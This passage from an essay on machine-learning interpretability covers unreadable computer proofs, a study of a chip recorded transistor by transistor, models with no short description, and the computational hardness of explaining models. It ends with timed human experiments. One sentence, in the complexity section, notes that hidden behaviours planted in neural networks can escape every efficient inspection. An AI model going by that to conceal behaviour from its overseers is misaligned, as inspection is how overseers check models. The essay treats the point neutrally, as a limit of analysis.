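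However, Susan would be looking up each answer in the table when she needed it, much as the computer did with Thompson's chess table. If her predictions have to come from a mental model, the claim holds only where the machine-learning model's behaviour follows a pattern she can learn. Simple rules do not guarantee such a pattern. Beisbart mentions the Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is either live or dead, and its state in the next round depends only on its present state and the number of live squares around it. A child can learn these rules in a few minutes, but one arrangement of five live squares keeps changing for 1,103 rounds before it settles down, which nobody would guess from the rules.

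### Proofs too long to read

Mathematicians had a related argument about a proof that no person could read. In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours were enough to colour a map of the counties of England so that counties sharing a stretch of border had different colours. He asked whether this was true of every map. In 1976 Appel and Haken proved that it is, using a computer calculation that made the proof, in their words, "longer than has traditionally been considered acceptable". Scientific American's *How a Doodler’s Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math* gives the computer time as more than 1,000 hours.

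The idea of the proof is fairly simple. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take the smallest of them. Appel and Haken listed about 1,475 arrangements of countries and showed that this smallest map must contain at least one of them. They then showed that every arrangement on the list is "reducible", meaning that a map containing it cannot be the smallest that needs five colours. So no map needs five colours. According to Womack, a person can follow the proof that the list is complete. But nobody can read through the check that every arrangement is reducible.

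The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting this proof meant changing the idea of proof. As Womack reports his view, proofs are convincing, *formalizable* (someone could rewrite them as steps in a formal system of logic), and *surveyable*. A proof is surveyable if a mathematician can read it over in a human lifetime, so Tymoczko also used a time limit.

Formalizing a proof usually makes it harder to take in as a whole, because a formal proof spells out every step. Thomas Hales's proof about the densest way to stack equal spheres fills a few hundred pages in ordinary form. The computer-checked version expands to hundreds of millions of elementary inferences. A reader who spent five seconds on each would need almost sixteen years for every hundred million. People learn why the result is true from the ordinary version, which leaves out nearly all of those steps.

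Tymoczko compared using a computer in a proof to relying on Simon, a Martian genius who sometimes justifies a step by writing that the proof is too long but he has verified it. Other Martians accept these steps because they regard him as a genius, although they can reconstruct only some of his results. Womack describes several replies to Tymoczko. Paul Teller thought that people want proofs to be surveyable so that they can check them, and that a computer extends their means of checking, just as pencil and paper or a table of logarithms does. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that ordinary calculation already depends on the kind of assumptions that worried Tymoczko. Even for Gauss's sum, a person has to trust that the method is sound, that they carried it out correctly, and that they reported the result they obtained. A clerk who spent 2,200 years on one token would depend on such assumptions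 far more heavily, because they would not remember most of the notes.

This debate is mainly about whether mathematicians can *know* that the theorem is true, and unlimited time would largely settle that. A mathematician with enough centuries could check every arrangement by hand, which would make the proof surveyable for her. But she would mostly have learned that about 1,475 arrangements all pass the same test, and perhaps not why four colours are enough. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, William Thurston (1994) thought the controversy showed that people wanted to understand the proof, and had little to do with doubts about it.

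Later mathematicians reduced the list to 633 arrangements, which saves a reader a lot of time but does not obviously supply the missing reason. Thomas describes a new proof in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* but still says that the result "is not yet fully understood". Experts can therefore have a correct proof for decades, and even shorten it considerably, without being satisfied that they understand the result, though there may still be a better reason to find.

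### Full access to a microprocessor

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much complete access helps researchers analyse a machine that people already understand. They used a computer reconstruction of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early home computers and game consoles. The reconstruction had about 3,500 transistors (tiny electronic switches), and they could record the state of every one at every moment, which neuroscientists cannot do with brain cells. They ran three video games on it, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and analysed the recordings with standard neuroscience methods.

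In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time to see which games would still start. Some transistors were necessary for one game but not for the other two. Transistors do small, general jobs, such as forming part of a circuit that adds numbers, and a game fails if it needs the job that the disabled transistor did. No transistor in the chip is specialised for Donkey Kong, though a neuroscientist who found a brain cell with the same pattern might conclude that it was specialised for one behaviour. Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. They found some with a strong relationship, although these transistors had no direct role in setting the brightness.

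The analyses found real patterns, but they did not show how the chip is organised. An engineer would explain that it has registers that hold numbers, a unit that does arithmetic, and circuits that decode each instruction and send signals to the other parts. This explanation is much shorter than a list of 3,500 transistors, and it makes the function of each one understandable.

Jonas and Kording's study is good evidence that full access and a large amount of data are not enough to understand a system. It is weaker evidence about unlimited time, because they tried familiar methods and did not spend a long time inventing better ones. Engineers had designed the chip in parts with separate jobs, so a patient investigator would have had those parts to find. Nobody designs the parameters of a neural network this way, so a network may or may not divide into such parts.

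The physicist Steven Weinberg made a similar point about water, in a passage that Humphreys quotes. If a computer followed every molecule in a glass of water, the result would be "a mountain of computer tape", and it is hard to see how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Physicists who have the idea of temperature can calculate it from the motion of the molecules. Somebody without the idea would have to invent it first, and reading more of the tape would not necessarily help.

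### What a person can hold in mind

Bibal and Frénay report that Weihs and Sondhauss proposed a maximum of seven dimensions, based on George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. Later psychologists have mostly lowered the estimate. Nelson Cowan (2001), in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-term Memory*, put it at about four when people cannot rehearse or group the items. More time to study does not raise either limit much.

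But what counts as one item can change. The digits 1, 9, 4, 5, 2, 0, 0, 1 are eight items to somebody who reads them separately, and two to somebody who sees the years 1945 and 2001. Study time helps mainly because it lets people form larger chunks. *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof* (Lamberov, 2024) describes a way of surveying a proof by grasping elementary steps in groups, which lies between checking single steps and taking in the whole. A mathematician who reads "by symmetry" probably does something like this.

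Written notes also help, though they make up for limited memory better than for limited attention. Suppose a model consists of a thousand rules, each on its own card, and somebody wants to find rules that combine to produce odd results. Looking at each of the 499,500 pairs for five seconds would take about 29 days, and doing the same for every set of three would take about 26 years. A person with unlimited time could finish both searches and find every oddity that shows up when two or three rules are side by side. But if an effect depends on twenty rules at once, the person may be unable to take in all twenty cards together, even with them laid out on a table, until somebody finds a way to group them.

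Dividing the work among many people solves only part of the problem. If a million people shared the 14 billion steps for one token evenly, without waiting for each other, they would finish in about 19 hours. Each would have done 14,000 small sums, but nobody would know why the model produced that token.

*A Group Theory of Group Theory* (Steingart, 2012) describes how more than a hundred mathematicians divided up the work of classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of an important family of mathematical structures. The work took over thirty years. When mathematicians declared the classification complete in 1981, the proof filled between 5,000 and 10,000 journal pages across 300 to 500 articles. A contributor to the online discussion *Last Person Standing* (2009) wondered what would happen if nobody who fully understood the proof was left alive, and whether later mathematicians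 would use the result with misgivings.

Habgood-Coote and Tanswell use this case in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* to examine what it means for a group to know something. If a group can understand a model that none of its members understands, division of labour greatly extends what can be understood. But definitions of interpretability usually ask about a given person. An applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her loan gets little from a hundred specialists who each know one part of the answer, unless somebody can combine the parts into an account short enough for one person to understand.

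### Models with no short description

Some models have no account that short. A simple count is enough to prove it. Consider every possible model that approves or refuses loans on the basis of ten yes-or-no features. Each model gives a verdict on 1,024 possible applicants, and each verdict can go either way, so there are 2^1024 different models. Now consider every description of up to 1,000 bits, which is about 125 characters of ordinary text, or roughly the length of the two-clause summary of the loan tree. There are fewer than 2^1001 such descriptions, and each can describe at most one model exactly. The fraction of models with a description that short is therefore less than

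2^1001 / 2^1024 = 1 / 2^23

or about one in eight million.

A model chosen at random from this collection would almost certainly be little more than a list of 1,024 unrelated decisions. A clerk could look up any applicant in under two minutes, so the model would be easy to simulate. The clerk could also easily predict how a change in the input would change the output, by looking up a second applicant. But there would be no reasons behind the decisions to understand, however long someone studied them.

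DeDeo (2024), in *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons*, raises a similar problem about mathematics. Mathematicians often assume that a true claim has a good reason for being true. Yet results in the theory of computation suggest that a large number of theorems have only exponentially long proofs, and DeDeo argues that such proofs cannot serve as good reasons. Either mathematicians are skilled at finding the theorems that do have good reasons, or what they regard as good reasons doesn't always lead to equally good proofs. Something like the first possibility could affect research on neural networks. If researchers mostly publish the explanations they managed to find, their successes are weak evidence of how much of the networks' other behaviour has a short explanation.

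In *Understanding as Compression*, Daniel Wilkenfeld (2019) proposes that, roughly, one person understands something better than another if they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. Someone who knows the two clauses about affordability and guarantors can work out what the loan tree does with any application, and so understands it better than someone who has memorised a long list of its verdicts. On this theory, unlimited time improves understanding only if the person uses it to find a more compact representation, which is impossible if the list of verdicts is already the most compact one.

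The best reply to this argument is that the length of an explanation depends on its vocabulary, and people can learn new concepts. Someone who has the concept of a grandparent can say in one word what takes two lines to define in terms of parents. In 1990 the mathematician Paul Halmos predicted that within a hundred years first-year graduate students would prove both the four-colour theorem and the classification of finite simple groups as exercises, each in a couple of pages, using concepts that had become familiar by then.

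A new word can also shorten a description without helping anyone understand the model. If we called a random list of 1,024 verdicts a "blorp", the complete description of the model would be "it's a blorp", but a person would still have to learn all the verdicts to know what a blorp is. "Grandparent" does help, because it applies to countless families and connects with other things people know. So spending more time inventing concepts helps only if the model has regularities for them to capture, and the count shows that most possible models have hardly any.

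But trained models are not a random sample of possible models. A learning algorithm fits a model to records of real borrowers, whose behaviour follows some patterns, and a model that predicts new cases well must have captured at least some of them. So the count does not show that a bank's neural network makes decisions for no reasons anyone could grasp. The network may combine a few patterns that people can learn with a very large number of small, unrelated adjustments. A person could then understand much of what it does without ever finding a short account of the rest.

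Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher (2021), in *What is Interpretability?*, deny that complexity makes a neural network inexplicable. They consider four philosophical accounts of explanation, including explanation by laws and by the parts of a mechanism, and argue that neural networks can be explained under all four. If the weights and the input explain the output of a small network, they also explain the output of a large one, though the explanation is longer. It may also be harder for people to understand, but they treat understanding an explanation as separate from having one. A person can then *interpret* the explanation, which in their terms means turning it into one that is easier to understand.

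They seem to be right that an explanation always exists in this sense. The full calculation for one token is an explanation of why the model produced it, even if it takes 2,200 years to read. But the argument does not guarantee that interpretation will always succeed. For the random list of verdicts, every accurate explanation of the whole model is about as long as the list, because a shorter one would have to leave out or misstate some verdicts.

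If understanding a model means grasping reasons, the claim that "any model could be understood given an infinite amount of time" is false, because at least some models have no reasons short enough to grasp. Whether the claim is true of the models that people actually train is an open question, and the answer probably varies between models and between parts of a model's behaviour. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, which fits this variation better than dividing models into those people can understand and those they can't.

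## How fast does the work of answering questions about a model grow with its size?

The work of computing one prediction by hand is roughly proportional to the model's size. Questions about a model's behaviour can take far longer, because the answer may depend on every input the model could receive. Suppose a regulator wants to know how many kinds of applicant a bank's model would approve, and the model uses 30 yes-or-no features. The obvious method is to run the model on all 2^30 (about 1.07 billion) possible inputs, which takes about 34 years at one second each. With 60 features, it takes about 37 billion years.

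A computer a billion times faster can check a model with only 30 more features in the same time. A machine that checks a billion inputs a second finishes the 30-feature model in about a second, but needs 37 years for 60 features and 39 billion years for 90.

Someone with unlimited time could still finish the enumeration. What matters under a time limit is whether there is a much faster method.

### Efficient and hard questions

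Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A method that takes *n*³ steps for *n* features needs 27,000 steps for 30 features and 216,000 for 60. At one second per step, 60 features would take two and a half days. Doubling the number of features multiplies the work by eight, whereas with enumeration, going from 30 features to 60 multiplies it by about a billion.

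For many questions about models, nobody knows an efficient method. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) informally explains the main classes of such questions. A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if a yes answer can always be proved efficiently. One example is whether a refused applicant could get a loan by changing at most ten of her 60 features. There are about 93 billion ways to do that, and trying them all at a second each would take almost 3,000 years. But if somebody suggests the right changes, one run of the model proves that they work.

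A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe NP-hard problems have no efficient methods, though nobody has proved this.

For other questions, a "no" is easy to prove. One example is whether three particular features settle the bank's decision, whatever the values of the other 57. A single counterexample proves that they don't, and the question belongs to a class called coNP. Finding out whether *any* three features settle the decision is harder, because even someone who guesses the right three must then rule out counterexamples among all the combinations of the other 57. Questions of this form belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. The class #P contains counting problems such as the regulator's. Counting the inputs that a model approves is at least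 as hard as finding out whether it approves any.

### Explaining one decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used these classes to compare kinds of model. They define one kind as more interpretable than another, for a given question, if answering that question about it belongs to an easier class. They studied perceptrons (linear models with a threshold), multilayer neural networks, and decision diagrams (like decision trees, except that branches can rejoin). All the models take yes-or-no features and give a yes-or-no output.

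Their questions are easiest to see on a small perceptron. Suppose a bank gives an applicant 4 points for a steady job, 3 for a guarantor, 2 for savings and 1 for owning a home, and subtracts 3 for a missed payment. It approves anyone with at least 4 points. An applicant who has a steady job, a guarantor and a home, but no savings and no missed payments, gets 8 points, so the bank approves her.

At least two features would have to change for the bank to refuse her. Losing her job would lose her the most points but still leave her with 4, so no single change is enough. If she lost the guarantor too, she would have 1 point and the bank would refuse her. In general, a clerk can rank the features by how many points the applicant would lose if each changed, then change them in that order until the bank would refuse. With 60 features, ranking them by comparing every pair takes 1,770 comparisons,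 or about two and a half hours at five seconds each.

The smallest *sufficient reason* for her approval is the smallest set of her features that guarantees it, whatever the others are. Her job alone is not enough, because with a missed payment and nothing else in her favour she would have 1 point. Her job and guarantor together guarantee at least 4 points, so the smallest sufficient reason again has two features. We can find it using the same ranking.

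The last question requires counting how many of the 16 combinations of the other four features lead to approval when the bank knows only that somebody has a steady job. All eight combinations without a missed payment do, and so do five of the eight with a missed payment, for a total of 13. The ranking doesn't help, because different combinations of points can reach the threshold.

Barceló and colleagues also considered the simpler task of checking whether a given set of features is sufficient. Their results were as follows.

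| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the output | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting approved completions | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Multilayer networks are never in an easier complexity class than decision diagrams or perceptrons, which fits the common view that they are less interpretable. But decision diagrams are easier than perceptrons for one question and harder for another. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees, the standard example of a readable model. Exact counting is in the same complexity class for perceptrons as for multilayer networks.

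The tests on an applicant's path through a tree are already a sufficient reason, so the result for trees is surprising. But there may be a smaller reason, and the smallest may combine features that no single path tests. The loan tree from earlier first asks about missed payments, then asks people with a clean record about affordability and everyone else about a guarantor. Take someone with a missed payment, a guarantor and repayments of 25 per cent of income. The path gives the reason "missed payment and guarantor". "Guarantor and affordable repayments" is also sufficient, since the bank would approve this person with or without the missed payment, but no path tests both features. In a large tree, finding the smallest reason may require considering a huge number of such combinations.

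Neural networks are harder because they can compute any logical formula. A unit with weight −1 and a constant of 1 swaps yes and no. A unit that adds up *n* yes-or-no inputs, subtracts *n* − 1 and replaces negative results with zero outputs 1 only if every input is yes. Such units can be combined into a network that outputs 1 for every solution of a given logic puzzle and for nothing else. Finding out whether the network ever outputs 1 then means finding out whether the puzzle has a solution, which is the best-known NP-complete problem. Theorists have also shown that, under common cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviours can go undetected by every efficient inspection, though not by an unlimited one.

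Artelt and colleagues' overview includes other models that people tend to think of as simple. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard for decision lists, which are ordered if-then rules. For nearest-neighbour models, which judge a new case by the most similar past cases, finding the smallest change is NP-complete when the features are yes-or-no. Finding the smallest change is easy for one decision tree but NP-hard for a sum of many trees.

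They also proved that approximation can be hard. They scored a proposed change by combining its cost with how far the new output is from the one the user wants. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can always get within even an exponentially large factor of the best score. This holds for networks with one hidden layer, sums of trees and nearest-neighbour models, when the features are yes-or-no.

### Questions about the whole model

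Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, found that explaining a whole model is harder than explaining one decision for some models but not for others. They define a *global* sufficient reason as a set of features that determines the model's output for every possible input. The table compares the difficulty of finding the smallest such set with the difficulty for one decision.

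| Model | One decision | Every decision |
|---|---|---|
| Decision diagrams | NP-complete | Polynomial |
| Perceptrons | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Multilayer networks | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

For decision diagrams and networks, the global question is easier because it has only one minimal answer, the set of all features that ever make a difference. We can find this set by going through the features in any order and removing each one if the rest still determine the output. But a single decision can have several minimal reasons, as in the case of the applicant with the guarantor and the missed payment. In the worst case, the number of minimal reasons grows exponentially with the number of features.

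Perceptrons show the opposite pattern because it is hard to tell whether a feature with a small weight ever matters. Suppose one feature is worth 1 point, all the others are worth even numbers of points, and the threshold is 4. The others always add up to an even number, so the extra point never turns a refusal into an approval. For arbitrary weights, checking whether a feature matters may require searching through the possible totals. Bassan and colleagues prove that this is hard by reduction from a problem about which totals a set of numbers can reach.

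Here, the easier question is also the less informative one. For the loan tree, the global sufficient reason is all three features. From this we learn that the bank's decision depends on payment record, affordability and having a guarantor, but not how.

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, loosen the requirement so that a set of features only has to preserve the output with at least some chosen probability. For a global explanation, they average this probability over inputs. They prove that if the probabilities come from a fixed data set, an efficient method can find a global set from which no feature can be dropped, even for neural networks. Finding such a set for one decision remains NP-hard. The global set may not be the smallest possible.

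The difference arises because learning another feature can make the prediction for one person worse, even though it never makes the average prediction worse. In the points score, an applicant with a steady job, a guarantor and a missed payment, but no savings or home, has exactly 4 points, so the bank approves him. If all combinations are equally likely, knowing only about his job gives a probability of approval of 13 in 16, or about 81 per cent. Knowing about the missed payment too lowers it to 5 in 8, or about 63 per cent. A method that drops features one at a time can therefore stop too early, because it may be unable to drop any single feature even though it could drop several together.

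### Finding circuits inside a network

The questions so far have been about inputs and outputs. Researchers who look inside neural networks often search for a *circuit*, a small group of connected units responsible for some behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard this search is for multilayer networks.

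One version of the problem is to find a circuit of at most a given size that gives the same output as the full network on one input when every other unit is removed. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it. But a network with 1,000 units has about 2.6 × 10^23 groups of ten, and trying them all would take more than eight million years even at a billion groups a second. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this version is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on every input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

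The problem remains hard when the network has only a few layers, and the smallest circuit is also hard to approximate in all five ways they considered. They got similar results for finding a small group of units whose removal changes the output, and a group that changes the output when its activity is replaced with activity recorded on another input.

Other searches are efficient. Units that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another, such as pictures with and without dogs, are easy to find by running the network on both sets. Adolfi and colleagues also propose looking for a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one unit known to be essential to it. For example, somebody could take a network of 1,000 units and remove them one at a time until the output changes. If it changes when the 700th is removed, the 301 units left just before that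 reproduce the output, and the 700th is essential to them. This takes at most 1,000 removals. However, many of the other 300 units may do nothing useful, so the explanation may still be long.

Adolfi and colleagues think that popular circuit discovery methods, which also remove one component at a time, probably find something like quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why the circuits often contain unnecessary parts and why some fail on new inputs. This explanation is plausible, but the proofs cannot establish it, because they concern the hardest networks anyone could construct and the methods might fail on trained networks for other reasons.

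### Finding a model small enough to read

Even if we choose a simple type of model from the start, finding one that fits the data can be hard. Rüping collected several results that show this. It is NP-hard to find the smallest set of features that distinguishes all the past cases with different outcomes. It is also NP-hard to find a linear model that separates the cases using the fewest features, or to cover a set of cases with the fewest rules. The smallest decision tree is hard even to approximate to within any constant factor.

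The last result means that, if the smallest adequate tree has ten tests, an efficient method may return a tree with many times as many, and nobody may be able to tell that a much smaller one exists. A bank could then conclude that its problem needs a complex model when a better search would find a simple one. However, the search happens once, before anyone reads the model, so its computing time doesn't add to the time a clerk needs to understand the ten-test tree.

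A learning algorithm also doesn't have to find the smallest adequate model. If people can read a fifteen-test tree in the time available, it matters little that a twelve-test tree exists.

### Worst cases and ordinary models

An NP-hardness result means that no efficient method works for *every* model of a given kind, unless P = NP. The models a bank trains may all be easy to answer questions about. The proofs rely on models built to contain difficult puzzles, and there is no particular reason to expect a learning algorithm to produce those. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases as a limitation, and Artelt and colleagues call for more work on average cases. Adolfi and colleagues concede that some trained networks may have an internal structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise.

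Sometimes the hard cases depend on a detail that real models lack. For example, Barceló and colleagues show that counting for perceptrons becomes efficient when the weights are small whole numbers, as they are in most points scores. A clerk can go through the features in turn and keep a tally of how many combinations give each total. With 60 features worth at most 10 points each, there are at most 601 possible totals, so the tally takes about 36,000 additions. Some of the counts can have as many as eighteen digits, but even at a minute per addition, the clerk would finish in about 25 days. Checking every applicant at a second each would take 37 billion years.

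Hard problems also have practical solvers. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the NP-complete versions of circuit discovery can be translated into logic puzzles that good software exists to solve. Bassan, Amir and Katz note that existing tools for verifying neural networks could find a global sufficient reason with a number of queries proportional to the number of features. Each query is a hard problem that could take very long in the worst case, but some will be quick.

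Approximate answers are also often enough. Running a network on 1,000 randomly chosen applicants with steady jobs gives an estimate of the share it approves, usually within about three percentage points of the true share. This works for any number of features, though the sample would almost certainly miss a single strange case among a billion billion. The estimate would probably satisfy the bank's planning department, but it would not satisfy an auditor looking for that one case.

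Conversely, efficient methods can still be too slow for a person. A full twenty-level decision tree has about a million possible outcomes. Finding the smallest change that flips a decision is easy in theory, because it only requires comparing the applicant with the path to each outcome. At twenty comparisons per path and five seconds per comparison, this would take a person over three years. The complexity classes measure how work grows with the size of the model as written down, and a rule that a linear model can express in one line may require an enormous tree. Suppose a bank approves anyone who meets at least 31 of 60 conditions. A clerk can apply this rule by counting to 31, but a decision tree must check at least 30 conditions before reaching any verdict, so it needs at least 2^30 outcomes, or about a billion.

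All these results concern computing an answer, which a person may still not understand. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) accepts that interpretability is subjective and uses the succinctness of an explanation as a stand-in. Barceló and colleagues also don't claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability. Suppose a computer proves that the smallest sufficient reason for refusing a loan contains 40 of the applicant's 60 features. The proof may have taken a week to compute, but the applicant can read the list in a few minutes. She then knows that those 40 facts were enough to settle the decision and that no shorter list would have been, but she may not understand what they have to do with repaying a loan.

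## How long do people take to work through models of different sizes?

People usually take longer to answer a question about a very small model when the question requires more steps, but the size of the whole model is a poor guide to how many steps a question requires. These findings come from several experiments that timed people as they answered questions about models such as decision trees with at most eleven outcomes and neural networks with three hidden units. Before these experiments, researchers had assumed for many years that people understand small models more easily than large ones, but hardly anyone had checked. The machine-learning researcher Michael Pazzani wrote in 2000 that no study had shown this, and Bibal and Frénay report that Huysmans and colleagues found the situation unchanged in 2011.

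### Counting a model's operations

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* reports an experiment by Dylan Slack, Sorelle Friedler and two colleagues. They predicted that people would take longer to work through a model, and make more mistakes, the more operations a computer performs to run it on one input. To count the operations, they rewrote the prediction programs for three kinds of model in plain Python and logged each elementary instruction as the programs ran. They counted logical operations, such as comparisons, and arithmetic operations, among which they included fetching a value from memory.

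In a decision tree, each test takes three operations. The program fetches a value, checks whether it has already reached an outcome, and compares the value with the cut-off. In their example, a path with five tests takes 17 operations and a path with ten tests takes 32. Both numbers fit the formula

operations = 3*d* + 2

where *d* is the number of tests on the path. The loan tree has two tests on every path, so a prediction would take eight operations. The clerk needed only four steps, partly because a person can see at a glance whether a branch ends in a verdict.

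The count measures the work of simulating one prediction, so it includes only the tests on that prediction's path. For the full twenty-level tree, this comes to 62 operations.

In the experiment, the linear model and the neural network each put every input through the same calculation, so the count does not depend on the input.

### Trees, regressions and small networks

Slack and his colleagues recruited 1,000 people online, all with at least a high-school education, and paid them $3.50 each. They trained the models on artificial data whose inputs were whole numbers labelled with letters, so nobody could use knowledge of the subject to guess an answer. Each person worked on a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network, in random order. For each model, participants first had to work out the output for one input, and then the output after a small change to that input.

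Participants saw the tree as a diagram. For the logistic regression, they filled in a worksheet, multiplying each input by its weight, adding up the results, and putting the total into a formula they could type into a search engine. For the neural network, they filled in the same kind of worksheet for each of the three hidden units and then for the output. A network like this with five inputs has only 22 parameters. For the question about the changed input, participants could see their earlier answers but had no worksheet for a new calculation.

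The analysis covers the 930 people who said they had really tried and who solved a simple addition problem correctly. The correct answers were split evenly between "yes" and "no", so guessing would give a score of about 50 per cent on each question.

| Model | Simulation correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
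| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

These scores overstate how many participants could simulate the models, because some could have guessed correctly. If everyone who couldn't work out an answer tossed a coin, only about 54 per cent of participants simulated the tree, 27 per cent the regression and 20 per cent the network. By the same estimate, only 7 per cent worked out the answer for the changed input to the network. The score of 54 per cent on that task is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The difference between the simulation scores for the regression and the network could also be due to chance.

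Simulation took longer as the number of operations rose, as the researchers had predicted. It took noticeably longer for networks than for the other models, sometimes more than 30 minutes. Based on pilot studies, the researchers had expected most people to finish the whole survey in 20 to 30 minutes. They concluded that people cannot simulate even these networks when time is short.

With five inputs, the network takes about 40 steps: 18 multiplications, 18 additions and four comparisons. At five seconds a step, that takes three minutes and twenty seconds. The slowest participants took at least nine times as long, perhaps because they were multiplying three-digit numbers by decimals or because they left the computer for a while. At their speed, one prediction from a network with a million parameters would take nearly three years instead of 116 days.

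Slack and colleagues took the much shorter times on the changed input as a sign that participants had reasoned about the change. That is plausible for the tree, since participants did just as well on the second question as on the first. They could often have seen that the changed value affected none of the tests on the path, or only the last one. It is much less plausible for the network, where participants did no better than chance and may have answered quickly because they had given up on the calculation. A shorter version of *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* adds that time spent on the changed-input questions also rose with the number of operations, most clearly for trees.

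Participants made more mistakes on trees as the number of operations rose, but accuracy showed no clear trend for regressions or networks. The researchers suggest that some participants never understood the worksheets, which would hide any effect of size. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, and the researchers suggest that people may struggle with any model that takes more than about 100 operations.

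This threshold is uncertain because only networks were that large. The regressions all took fewer operations than the networks, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of the kind of model. By the formula above, a tree would need 33 tests on one path to pass 100 operations, and a diagram of that tree might not fit on a participant's screen.

### What slows down the readers of a tree

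A second experiment used only decision trees and varied their shape. *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) used trees that sort animals into classes such as mammals, birds and fish by features such as whether they have a backbone. The trees had between 3 and 11 outcomes, and answering a question required one to seven tests. The participants were data-mining experts, other computing specialists and students in Slovenia and Croatia. Sixty-nine people did the first task, and 52 finished the whole survey.

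| Task | Mean time | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 17.8 seconds | 97.6% |
| Say which features would have to change, or stay the same, to put an animal in another class | 27.3 seconds | 87.7% |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 15.9 seconds | 96.0% |
| Find the unusual feature of some animals in a class | 25.9 seconds | 72.8% |

*Question depth* had the strongest influence on time. Piltaver and colleagues define it as the number of tests down to the deepest outcome a person needs to look at to answer the question. In the classification task, they compared questions that differed by one step in depth, about trees with the same number of outcomes and the same number of branches at each test. The deeper question took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons. The total number of outcomes also mattered, but only for nontrivial questions, because the reader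 can ignore deeper branches when the answer is near the top of the tree.

The total number of outcomes mattered more when participants rated how easy a tree was to understand as a whole. Their ratings of eleven trees had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of outcomes, compared with 0.57 for the tree's depth. Over 90 per cent of participants found a tree with four outcomes easier than a tree with ten. So a person can rate a large tree as hard to understand and still answer most questions about it quickly.

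People also took longer to check a statement, and made more mistakes, if it contained a negation. This effect was larger than the effect of the depth of the question, the number of outcomes or the number of branches at each test. A bank that gives its clerks a smaller tree could lose all the time it saved if it words their instructions with negations.

The task of finding an unusual feature is close to what an auditor does. One tree put most birds under one outcome and the few flightless ones under another, and participants had to notice that not flying was the odd feature. They took less than half a minute on average, but answered wrongly more than a quarter of the time. The experts were right 89 per cent of the time and the students 64 per cent, though the students took only about three seconds longer. The trees had at most eleven outcomes and covered familiar animals. An auditor whom nobody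 has warned might well miss the effect of a missed payment in the loan tree, even though that tree has only four outcomes.

### Tables, lists and sets of rules

The same model can take longer to read in one format than in another. Huysmans and colleagues compared decision tables, trees and written rules in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). According to Piltaver and colleagues, participants classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. The experiment measured their accuracy, speed and confidence. The results favoured tables in which every case matches exactly one entry. The participants were all business students who had never used any of the three formats, so the result may not hold for people who have worked with trees for years.

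Size is a problem for a table like this, which may need a separate entry for each of the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no features. Bibal and Frénay note that Huysmans and colleagues ended by asking how useful the formats would remain beyond a certain size.

In a decision list, the first rule that applies determines the prediction, whereas each rule in a *decision set* applies independently of the others. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* describes an argument by Lakkaraju and colleagues (2016) that decision sets are more interpretable than lists because a reader can split them into separate patterns.

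Counting steps supports the argument. Suppose a bank has ten rules with three conditions each, and a clerk wants to know whether the tenth rule decides a particular application. In a set, she checks only that rule's three conditions. Each takes two steps, a look-up and a comparison, so at five seconds a step she needs 30 seconds. In a list of the same size, she must also check that none of the first nine rules applies. The total is then two minutes if each of those rules fails at its first condition, and five minutes if each fails only at its last.

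However, two rules in a set may both apply and give different verdicts, so the bank needs a way to settle such conflicts, as Fürnkranz points out in *Towards Interpretable Rule Learning*. The clerk then has to check the other rules after all, or at least those with the opposite verdict.

Fürnkranz also gives an example in which the shorter model may be harder to use as an explanation. Suppose a model outputs "yes" if an even number of its features are present. With ten features, a plain rule set needs 512 rules, each with ten conditions. Reading them all at five seconds a condition would take about seven hours. A shorter model goes through the features one at a time and tracks whether the count so far is even or odd. It needs only a handful of rules for each feature, and a person can apply it to a case in under two minutes.

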